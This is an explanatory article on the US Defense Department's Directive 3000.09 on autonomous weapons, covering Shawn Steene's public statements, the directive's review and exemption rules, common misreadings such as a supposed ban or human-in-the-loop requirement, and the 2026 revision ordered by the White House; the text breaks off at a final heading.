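# Shawn Steene and the mistaken belief that the Pentagon bans autonomous weapons

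## Who Shawn Steene is and what he has said in public

Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Defense Department's policy on weapons that can pick out and attack targets on their own. The department issued it in November 2012 and issued a revised version on January 25, 2023. The directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a person to approve every shot, though many people, including senior officers, believe it does one or the other. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the term used in United Nations talks.

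Even people who work on the subject make this mistake. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop", and gave existing department policy as the reason. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes Pelini and adds, "He is simply wrong."

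Shawn Steene, a career official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, managed the directive and explained it in public. His known public statements on the subject are a podcast interview, a recorded talk and a co-written article. People usually quote the explanations of Michael Horowitz, a political appointee who spoke for the department when it rewrote the policy, so it is easy to credit Steene with things he is not on record as saying.

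### The directive and its vocabulary

A Pentagon directive is an internal order that sets policy for the department and assigns responsibilities to its offices. It is not a statute, and the department can change it without a vote in Congress. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its stated purpose is to set policy and assign responsibilities for "developing and using" autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, and to set guidelines that make failures less likely and less damaging. This suggests that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons.

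The department must review each directive every ten years and then cancel, extend or revise it, as Horowitz explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). A president can order an earlier update. On June 5, 2026, Donald Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds a requirement to review key guidance every year. The 90 days ran out in early September, but the 2023 text is still the latest known public version.

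Three terms matter for everything that follows.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after somebody has activated it, it can pick targets and engage (attack) them with no more input from an operator. A robot vacuum cleaner works in a similar way, since a person switches it on and it finds the crumbs on its own. The US Navy has had such a weapon since 1980, the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range. A sailor normally controls its fire directly, but Horowitz describes an automatic mode for when more threats come in than a person can track.

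A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. It is like a driverless taxi, which steers itself through traffic but goes to the address the passenger typed in. Most of today's precision-guided weapons are semi-autonomous.

The directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop," which means that a person must approve each engagement. A banking app has a human in the loop if the customer must confirm every payment, but not if it pays the electricity bill each month under the customer's standing instruction. Much of the confusion over US policy comes from treating these two kinds of human involvement as the same.

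### A career civil servant

Steene has worked since 2000 in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff around the defense secretary. *Shawn Steene*, his author page at the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, describes his work there as "a variety of regional and functional policy portfolios". His part of the office, under the under secretary for policy, issued the 2023 directive. His job title has changed over the years, and one title, from late 2023, was senior policy advisor for autonomous weapons policy and directed-energy weapons (lasers, high-power microwaves and the like) policy.

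CNA's *Terminator or Data?*, the notes to a podcast episode on which Steene appeared, describes him as the directive's manager, which does not mean he wrote it. Paul Scharre, now at the think tank CNAS, says in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that he led the working group that drafted the 2012 original. Horowitz credits the 2023 version to the office he worked in, without naming its staff. Steene may well have had a hand in that version, but this is a guess from job titles: the Lieber Institute also lists him as senior policy advisor for emerging capabilities, and Horowitz ran the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

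CNA also places Steene in the US delegation to the United Nations discussions of LAWS. These discussions (the CCW talks) take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts meets, the chair drafts a report, and the member states adopt it by consensus, so one objecting state can delay it. The group had no working description of LAWS until November 2024, when the experts provisionally agreed to characterize a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks (Congressional Research Service, 2025). This is close to the Pentagon's definition.

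The United States went into these talks opposed to a new treaty. Before the March 2023 session, Breaking Defense (2023), a trade news site, obtained a State Department statement of the US position. Washington wanted voluntary restraint and feared that a binding ban would hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in the countries that complied. A delegate representing that position had a practical reason to care whether foreign diplomats understood what US policy permitted.

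### The podcast of July 2018

Steene's earliest known public explanation of the directive is an interview on *AI with AI*, a podcast from CNA, a research organization that works largely for the US Navy. CNA released the interview on July 20, 2018 (CNA, 2018). Larry Lewis, who directed CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence and whose work covered civilian casualties and lethal autonomy, replaced the regular hosts.

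CNA's notes on the episode are one paragraph long, and amount to a list of topics. Steene and Lewis discussed US policy and what Directive 3000.09 "actually means". They talked about how the future of AI might look more like Data, the conscientious android of *Star Trek*, than like Skynet, the machine intelligence that sets out to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. From there they went on to common misconceptions about AI and autonomy in military applications, and to how those misconceptions show up in the UN talks. (The suggestion that delegates in Geneva should have to watch *Star Trek* appears to be the note-writer's joke.)

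The 2018 episode is good evidence that Steene thought misunderstandings were common enough to discuss in public, and that he saw them at work in Geneva. He may also have told listeners that the directive bans nothing, but the notes don't establish this. The word "actually" hints that somebody had been getting the policy wrong, but the notes mention misconceptions only about AI and military autonomy in general, and identify none of them. Because the notes only list topics, they don't show what he took the misunderstandings to be or how he answered them.

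### The talk for the Naval Postgraduate School meeting

Steene also recorded a presentation for the Policy and Ethics for Intelligent Autonomous Systems Technical Exchange Meeting. The presentation was titled "Autonomous Weapons Systems Policy for U.S. Government and the Department of Defense". The Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in California, posted the recording and slides a week before the meeting. The school listed his job at the time as senior force developer for emerging technologies.

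The school's notices are undated, but Steene almost certainly spoke between 2018 and 2022. Two of the speakers, Merel Ekelhof and Alka Patel, came from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 and folded into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. The policy Steene presented would therefore have been the original 2012 directive, not the reissue.

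His audience at the meeting was different from the podcast's. It included Defense Department specialists in autonomy, academics, and researchers from federally funded laboratories. The Naval Postgraduate School listed speakers from the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, along with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Larry Lewis again. These people design and test autonomous systems or advise those who do, so a false belief among them that policy forbids a project could do real harm. The notices give the title of Steene's talk but no summary, so they don't show what he argued.

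### The article on the Political Declaration

The only substantial text under Steene's name appeared on November 13, 2023, ten months after the department reissued the directive. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) goes through the American diplomatic initiative of that name paragraph by paragraph. Chris Jenks is a law professor and was then senior law-of-war advisor to the Army's top lawyer. According to a disclosure in the article, Steene helped develop the Declaration and Jenks did not.

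The Declaration is a set of guidelines that states can endorse. The United States launched it at a summit in The Hague in February 2023, and on November 1 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. Horowitz put the number at 51, including the United States, in an interview on January 9, 2024, published as CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). Russia and China had not endorsed it. The guidelines have no legal force, as Steene and Jenks say more than once, and campaigners for a treaty criticized the Declaration for this.

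It contains ten measures, lettered A to J. States should review whether their military AI complies with international law, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence applications, train the people who use the systems, test the systems throughout their life, and keep the ability to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks spend much of their commentary on what the wording covers. They write that "military AI capabilities" covers payroll, recruitment, promotion boards and intelligence analysis as well as autonomous weapons, and is not a euphemism for the weapons. They treat autonomy as a spectrum, involving "a system operating without further human intervention after activation", which is close to the directive's wording.

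Some of their comments show how carefully the drafters had chosen what to require. States should "minimize" unintended bias because nobody could eliminate it. AI should be transparent to, and auditable by, a state's own defense personnel, not outsiders. Testing should be stricter where failure would do more harm. As an example of an off-switch, they give the automatic self-destruct system on a space rocket, which is safer because it can react faster than a person watching a screen.

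Steene and Jenks mention Directive 3000.09 once, under paragraph C, on oversight by senior officials. They cite the directive's senior reviews as an example. Unless a listed exception applies, an autonomous weapon must pass one review before formal development starts and another before the military fields it. This is the clearest statement about the directive that carries Steene's name, and he shares it with a co-author. It is incompatible with a ban, since a forbidden weapon would not need approval before fielding. But Steene and Jenks were illustrating a point about oversight, and they do not mention that anyone misreads the directive or set out to correct the mistake.

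The article is also relevant to the belief about a human in the loop, but only because none of its ten measures requires a person to approve each engagement. The closest is paragraph G, under which the people who use a system, or approve its use, should understand it well enough to make "context-informed judgments". Steene and Jenks connect this to automation bias, the habit of following a machine's recommendation without thinking. An operator who taps "confirm" by reflex would not meet this measure, even though a human would be in the loop.

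### Horowitz and the two misunderstandings

Steene appears to have published nothing on the 2023 rewrite. Horowitz, a political scientist from the University of Pennsylvania who joined the Pentagon in April 2022, spoke publicly for the department. On the day of the reissue, he told reporters that one aim was "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" of the policy, and that the update was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. He also said the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's announcement, likewise described the core of the directive as unchanged.

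Horowitz gave a fuller account a year later, in the CSIS interview. He said people both outside and inside the Pentagon had misunderstood the old policy. Outsiders who followed the issue "thought that DOD was maybe building killer robots in the basement". Inside, the wording confused people, and some officials thought it prohibited autonomous weapons with certain characteristics, or autonomous weapons altogether. He called the revision mostly a "good governance move", meant to make clear what the policy did and did not allow.

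The department also had more routine reasons to revise the directive. The ten-year review was due. The old directive predated the department's ethical principles for AI and its new AI office, gaps Horowitz had already pointed to in 2022, in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The war in Ukraine had also shown that a drone that cannot operate without its remote pilot becomes useless when the enemy jams the radio link.

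It is hard to tell from this how widespread the belief in a ban was. In January 2024 Horowitz said that "some" people in the department held it. By May 2025, when he had left government and was writing in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, he said "many". He gave no count either time, and he had an interest in making the point, because he wanted the services to adopt autonomy faster and thought imaginary rules were slowing them down. His account of the outsiders is even less precise. It caricatures the critics, whose published objections were more specific than robots in a basement. His account of the insiders has better support, since Colonel Pelini had said much the same thing on the record two years before the rewrite. Horowitz conceded in 2025 that the myths had persisted even after the update made the text clearer, and that senior defense leaders still sometimes spoke of a human-in-the-loop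 requirement, though the department had never written one.

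## What the directive says, and three ways it is misread

The 2023 text of the directive, which the Pentagon has been under orders to revise since June 2026, is about two dozen pages long. Most of it deals with testing, training and which office does what. The rules people get wrong are in a few paragraphs near the front, a flowchart and some glossary entries.

### Which weapons need extra approval

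The Department of Defense directive covers the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance with a laser. An unarmed surveillance drone is therefore outside the policy, however autonomous it is.

Every weapon the policy covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", work in realistic tests against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. The limit on area was not in the 2012 version, and Scharre concludes from it that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon with no limits on time and geography.

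Some autonomous weapons must also pass the senior review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before it is fielded, or put into operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Formal development starts fairly late, after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design.

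Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets;
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, on the same two conditions;
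- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

An operator "supervises" a weapon in this sense if he or she can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. Under the list, an autonomous weapon designed to select people as targets is never exempt, but it can still get approval through the senior review.

Exempt weapons go through ordinary testing, legal review and purchasing, and the 2023 text calls for a written record of why the exemption applies. Scharre compares this to adding a box to check. Under the 2012 version, nobody in the purchasing system had to ask whether a weapon needed the review.

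At the first review, officials verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, accounts for the risk to people and things that aren't targets, and makes failures rarer and less harmful. They also want a test plan, a preliminary legal review and, if the weapon uses AI, a plan for following the department's AI principles. By the second review, the developers need test results from realistic conditions, training for operators, controls they can readily understand, a finished legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. CSIS counted 11 requirements across the two reviews in the 2012 version, and the 2023 text has 14.

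The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any one of the three under secretaries, or the vice chairman, can ask for a waiver. Scharre points out that they no longer all need to agree, because the 2023 text has an "or" in its list of officials where the 2012 version had an "and". The 2012 version also ruled out waiving the legal review, and the 2023 waiver clause has no such limit. But a separate paragraph orders the military services to conduct legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the waiver doesn't apply to that paragraph, so the change matters less than it seems to. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says that the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires Congress to be notified of any waiver.

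### Four weapons in the flowchart

The flowchart, which is new in the 2023 text, shows which weapons need the senior review. A weapon goes through the ordinary purchasing process if it is meant only for semi-autonomous use, is already covered by an earlier approval, is a supervised system that defends crewed or uncrewed bases and vehicles by targeting equipment, or uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Any other weapon goes to the senior review, which ends either in permission to proceed or in the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

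A homing missile that a pilot fires at an enemy aircraft she has picked out is semi-autonomous, because she chose the target even though the missile steers itself. It needs no senior review. A missile that locks on only after launch also qualifies as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make the chosen target probably the only one within the seeker's reach when it switches on.

The pilot could also choose a particular group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. The glossary excludes "a particular model of tank or aircraft" from what it calls a specific target group, so a missile sent to hunt for any aircraft of a certain model counts as autonomous. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. Some cases remain unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade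 that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones now search for the tanks one by one, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected.

The Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles, is an autonomous weapon in its automatic mode. It still needs no senior review, because a sailor supervises it, it protects a crewed ship from sudden or massed attack, and it shoots at equipment. Horowitz says the gun is exempt because it is purely defensive, but under the 2023 text a defensive gun that picked out people would need the review. Exempt weapons can still be dangerous. Patriot air-defense missiles also have an automatic mode, and batteries in that mode mistakenly killed three US and British pilots in 2003,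 according to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021).

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that dates from the early 1990s, loiters over an area for up to nine hours and waits for radar signals. When a signal matches one in its onboard library of enemy radars, it homes in on the source and attacks without anyone approving the target. Just Security calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, while CSIS notes that its manufacturer acknowledges it as an autonomous weapon. It almost certainly qualifies under the glossary's rule about types, because the operator chooses a class of radars rather than a particular one. None of the exemptions covers a weapon that searches for targets to attack, so a Harpy developed by the Pentagon would need both approvals. If the Pentagon bought finished ones from Israel, it would presumably need only the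 approval before fielding.

If engineers update a remotely flown armed drone so that it can find and attack targets on its own when the enemy jams its radio link, it becomes an autonomous weapon, even if it has been in service for years. The 2023 text explicitly requires senior review for modifications of this kind, including when the drone can still be flown remotely. The drone needs another review if engineers later give it a substantially different set of targets, beyond what the officials approved. If an update only let the drone fly itself home after losing contact, it would stay exempt because it wouldn't be selecting targets.

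A drone is harder to classify if it can attack by itself but its owners don't let it. Anduril's Altius may be one such drone. Just Security reports that it can carry out a whole mission alone, but that the company's chief executive says an operator makes the final decision on each target. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the weapon is "intended" to function, so a drone like this could qualify. The 2023 text backs up that intention by forbidding the commanders who run US operations from using or modifying a weapon, without specific approval, in a way that goes beyond the exemptions.

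### A ban

The Pentagon officials whom Horowitz described believed that the directive bans autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service found the same mistake in "a number of news reports". Kahn (2023) writes in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that some leaders in the department saw the senior review as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade".

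Paragraph 1.2.c, which sets out the two rounds of approval, refutes these misreadings. It covers every autonomous weapon that isn't exempt, including weapons that select people, and the directive has no separate list of weapons that officials may not approve. Any weapon that nobody could use lawfully, autonomous or not, would fail its legal review.

The 2012 version probably encouraged the mistake by first listing the weapons that the military "may" use under ordinary procedures. One entry allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and ships, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". A reader who stopped there would reasonably conclude that anything else was forbidden, but the next paragraph allowed it with senior approval. The 2023 version puts the approval requirement before the exemptions.

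Even careful readers can still come close to the old mistake. In July 2026, Just Security concluded from "a natural reading" of the directive that the US military does not currently authorize the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The directive authorizes none in advance, but the responsible officials can approve one, and the directive does not show whether they have.

A related belief is that the directive restricts research. Horowitz treats this as a separate myth and replies that there is "nothing in the directive regulating" research and development, prototyping or experimentation. This is a little too strong, since the directive sets standards for design and testing. But he is right about the part that worries developers, because a laboratory can build a prototype of an autonomous weapon and experiment with it before anyone needs approval from three senior officials.

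### A human in the loop

In February 2021, Colonel Pelini gave the plainest example of the belief that a person must approve each engagement when he said that somebody "within the decision cycle" had to authorize it. CSIS found his belief remarkable because his office worked on defenses against small drones. The directive allows autonomous weapons for that purpose and exempts them from senior review.

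Pelini may have been right about what soldiers were allowed to do at the time, but wrong to give department policy as the reason. ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021), a repost of the department's own news story, attributes the requirement to rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire. The directive requires troops to follow those rules, which can be stricter than the directive itself.

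CSIS quotes General Mike Murray, the four-star head of Army Futures Command, as a second example of the same error, but the fuller account in Breaking Defense makes his case less clear. Speaking at a conference on the law of future war in April 2021, Murray imagined a hundred or more drones flying at American troops. He doubted that a person could make a hundred decisions to fire, or that anyone needed to when the targets were unmanned. For lethal force against people, he said, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process", and he said he thought this was "well within our current policies".

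Murray could have meant that policy required his line, or only that policy permitted it. If he meant that policy permitted it, he was right, because a general can be stricter than the directive. Breaking Defense called his position "official Defense Department policy", which it wasn't. The directive does draw a line between targeting people and targeting equipment, roughly where Murray did, but it requires senior review for weapons that target people, not a human in the loop.

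The most recent example came from the department itself. In June 2026, an unnamed official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the department's use of autonomous capabilities has always had a human operator "in the loop", as the department maintains in the directive. The 2023 text contains no such statement, and it defines autonomous weapons as ones that can pick their own targets once somebody has activated them. The Congressional Research Service uses "human in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and "human out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. Requiring a human in the loop would therefore rule out fully autonomous weapons, but the directive has a procedure for approving them.

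The directive requires an appropriate level of human judgment, which people can exercise well before a weapon picks its target. The Congressional Research Service describes this as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which is different from controlling it by hand. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses a computer-vision algorithm to look for its target after launch, while the enemy jams all communications so nobody can call it back. He still counts the commander's decision to authorize force and the operator's decision to launch as human judgment.

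He applies the same reasoning to uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends into a war zone to shoot down enemy bombers. The aircraft would find the bombers and fire without further human approval, and the commander would be accountable for the result. He thinks an autonomous tank would probably need much closer oversight because it would meet a far greater variety of targets and situations. The word "appropriate" allows for such differences. A US government paper of August 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, explains that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

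The standard has no stated minimum, and critics of the policy have objected to this. The 2023 text makes clear that nobody has to approve each shot, but not how much human judgment is required. Congress may not settle the question either. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defense bill in June 2026 that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, but according to NOTUS, the bill does not define that judgment.

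Why do officials keep getting this wrong? Horowitz thinks that they mix up two loops. There is always a person who approves the mission and sends the forces, so in a loose, operational sense a human is always in the loop, and the official who spoke to NOTUS may have meant no more than that. At the tactical level, where a particular weapon fires at a particular target, there may be nobody. He would like the department to drop the phrase for autonomous weapons and talk about human responsibility for the use of force. (Nuclear weapons are the exception. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy does promise a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use them.)

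### A ten-year moratorium

Human Rights Watch, an international advocacy group, made a different mistake about the 2012 version. Kahn quotes the group as calling it "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons", which would mean that the Pentagon had given up such weapons for a fixed period.

The 2012 directive, in a copy with minor administrative changes from May 2017, contains no temporary halt on autonomous weapons. Its stated purpose covers "the development and use" of autonomous functions in weapons, and it requires two rounds of senior approval, much as the 2023 text does. Kahn traces the idea of a halt to the directive's ten-year life, which some observers took as a sign that the department was only stalling, but every Pentagon directive comes up for review after ten years. If this one had simply expired, the department would have lost only the duty to seek senior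 approval, since it had never given up the freedom to build autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch had some reason for its reading. The weapons it worried about could not enter formal development without senior officials' approval, and if officials never gave it, the effect would look much like a halt. But they could have given it at any time during those ten years.

Kahn also claims that this misreading "contributed to the birth" of Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. But a group of non-governmental organizations founded the campaign in October 2012, before the Pentagon issued the directive on November 21. The campaign didn't launch publicly until April 2013, so the idea of a moratorium could have helped it attract attention by then, but Kahn gives no evidence of this.

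## Whether the review process amounts to a ban in practice

Some people accept that the directive lets officials approve autonomous weapons, but think the senior review is so demanding that nobody attempts it, so the directive stops these weapons about as well as a ban would. This is consistent with the directive's first ten years, when the Pentagon didn't acknowledge that any weapon had gone through the review. But developers could have had other reasons for never requesting a review.

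### How demanding the review is

Gregory Allen, whose 2022 CSIS article corrected Colonel Pelini, called the senior review "incredibly rigorous". A weapon's sponsors had to present considerable evidence on each of the 11 requirements, then get signatures from the country's highest-ranking military officer and two under secretaries. In 2025, Horowitz described the reviews as "a simple checklist" based on existing rules and denied that they unduly burdened any military service.

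The two descriptions are compatible. Horowitz was talking about what the review requires, which is mostly what any weapon should be able to show, such as that it works and that troops can use it lawfully. Allen was also talking about the effort of getting approval. Even if the requirements are mostly ordinary, needing senior officials to sign off twice could lead developers to put off a project.

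Allen also worried about how often a weapon would need another review. Developers retrain a machine-learning model on new data when battlefield conditions change. He warned that if every retraining required another senior review, a formidable barrier could become insurmountable. He suggested that officials approve the procedure for retraining and testing, and specify which new features would require another review.

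The 2023 text partly deals with this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a weapon that changes through machine learning must be tested and evaluated again. Only changes that go beyond what officials approved require a new senior review, so routine retraining probably doesn't need three senior signatures.

Allen didn't think the review amounted to a ban. He wanted a high standard for approval, opposed a broad rewrite of the policy, and mainly asked the department to explain it better.

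### The record of reviews

In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Horowitz confirmed in 2022, according to FedScoop, that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. Allen wrote that same year that no organization in the department "has even tried". In March 2023, Kahn knew of no evidence that this had changed.

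By then the department had stopped answering the question. At a briefing on January 30, 2023, five days after the department reissued its directive, officials told groups affiliated with Stop Killer Robots that they couldn't comment on specific weapons. Mary Wareham, the campaign's founding coordinator, described the briefing to Breaking Defense for its article *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*.

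DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* gives the fullest account of the department's silence. Horowitz told its reporter in the summer of 2023 that there were always "lots of conversations" about different systems, but he wouldn't discuss any of them. In August, an unnamed senior department expert on autonomy said that the process had started but the details were classified. In September, a spokesperson again declined to comment on particular weapons, without giving an explicit reason.

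The August remark is the best public evidence that reviews have begun, but it is weak. It comes from one unnamed expert, and "process" could mean a full review of a particular weapon or only the early work of deciding which weapons need one. The expert didn't say that any weapon had passed.

Congress may know more, because the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 requires the department to report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These reports must include weapons that skipped the review under a waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Since the fiscal 2026 act, the department must also notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. If the waiver lasts longer than expected, the department doesn't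 have to send a second notice.

According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons.

### Why there may have been nothing to review

Allen called the lack of attempts "perhaps the strongest proof" of how rigorous the review was. This overstates the evidence, because if nobody applied, the review never refused anyone, and developers may have stayed away either because it deterred them or because they had nothing to submit.

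Breaking Defense offered two explanations for the 2019 statement. Either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any that did. No such waiver is publicly known, but the department did not have to report waivers to Congress at the time.

Perhaps no proposed weapon needed the review. Developers don't need senior approval for laboratory work and field experiments, and even the most advanced programs were still at that stage in early 2023, according to Breaking Defense. Its examples were the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones, and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord ships. The automatic modes of the Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis defenses were exempt from review.

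The technology was also immature. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after Trump's memorandum of June 2026, argues that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do everything on its own, from planning its route without GPS to choosing how to strike. Russia's V2U came closest. But Israel built the radar-hunting Harpy in the early 1990s, so immature technology can't be the whole explanation. A new American version would have needed the review, and apparently nobody in the department requested it. Perhaps the services didn't want such a weapon or wanted to avoid the paperwork.

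Design choices could also hide a deterrent effect of the review. Militaries have good reasons to require an operator's approval for attacks by a weapon that could attack alone, including the risk of hacking or of hitting the wrong target, as Just Security notes. But a program manager could also require it just to avoid the senior review. The weapon would then never appear in any record of reviews, and nobody outside the program would know why it needed an operator's approval.

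The best evidence for a ban in practice would be a weapon that its sponsors dropped or weakened because of the review. Kahn reports that some leaders treated the review as a barricade, but names neither the leaders nor any project they gave up. Colonel Pelini believed that policy limited what his office could do, but he was thinking of the nonexistent human-in-the-loop rule, not the senior review.

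Horowitz believes that myths about the directive create "imaginary — and then real — barriers", because people hold back for fear of bureaucracy. If he is right, the directive deters people mostly because they misunderstand it, and a clear explanation would solve much of the problem. If Allen is right about the signatures, some of the deterrent effect would remain even if everyone understood the policy. Both could be true, but it is wrong to call the review process a ban when there are no known refusals.

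### A "green light" for developers

The 2023 rewrite expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24. Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, thought the longer version would make the process easier rather than add red tape. He told Breaking Defense that it was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers", because they could now see what they would have to go through and which criteria to satisfy.

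Scharre agreed that the old process had been obscure. Developers were told that they needed a review, but not how to start one or whom to talk to. The 2023 text set up a permanent working group to advise senior officials and, as Horowitz described it, to act as a clearing house for people unsure whether their weapon needs a review. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought the group would be useful, but that much would depend on its members.

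The rewrite also let more weapons skip the review. Kallenborn cited the new exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment. He said a robot dog that carries supplies could have an autonomous cannon to protect itself, and if it came near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval. The exemption doesn't allow the dog to target people, but tanks usually have people inside. Kallenborn argued that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defensive. Scharre noted that the exemption for defending bases and ships now also covers networked defenses, whose human supervisor may be somewhere else.

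Horowitz told Defense One (2023) that the department wanted the list of exemptions to be understood as exemptions from the review, not as a list of what people could or couldn't do. Wareham, who wants autonomous weapons banned, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and facilitated their development.

Klare, Scharre and Wareham disagree about whether the United States should build such weapons, so it is significant that none of them saw the new text as a barrier. But a clearer process mainly makes it easier to ask for approval. Weapons that still need the review face more requirements than before, and no public record shows whether officials have become more willing to approve them.

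### The revision that Trump ordered

By 2026 the Pentagon was openly pushing to be free to use AI in autonomous weapons. In February and March it took what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The dispute suggests that the department did not think its own policy made such weapons impossible.

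The memorandum that Trump signed in June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to issue an update that accounts for AI's changing capabilities, respects the chain of command and follows the memorandum's general policy on AI.

That general policy includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The phrase applies to AI across all the national security agencies, and the memorandum doesn't identify the senior review as a barrier. The policy also calls for reliable and controllable AI, with rigorous testing, so Hegseth could cite it either to shorten the review or to keep it. He would probably prefer to shorten it, because his own AI strategy of January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, declares that "speed wins".

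Three months after the September deadline, no revised directive or official explanation for the delay is publicly known. The department must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change, so Congress should learn of a new version even if the public doesn't.

A revision could also send more systems to review. *Defining Autonomy* favors faster adoption of autonomy, but it urges the department to count targeting software as an autonomous weapon if the software can select targets and order strikes without an operator, even when a separate drone delivers the explosives. That definition would bring many more systems under the directive.

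Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, feared that the department would cut too much. In his June 12 letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and disrupted reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then refuse to let US forces use their bases or airspace. He thought adversaries might provoke such accidents by manipulating weapons the Pentagon had fielded hastily. He asked whether the department had assessed that threat and briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. Gallego wanted answers by June 26 and had none when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent the letter.

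Gallego's letter treats the existing reviews as a working safeguard. No completed senior review is on the public record, so it is as hard to check whether that review works as a safeguard as whether it blocks weapons. Horowitz was less worried about the revision and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he also thought Congress should pass a law to keep people central to decisions about force.

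### Congress and the new command

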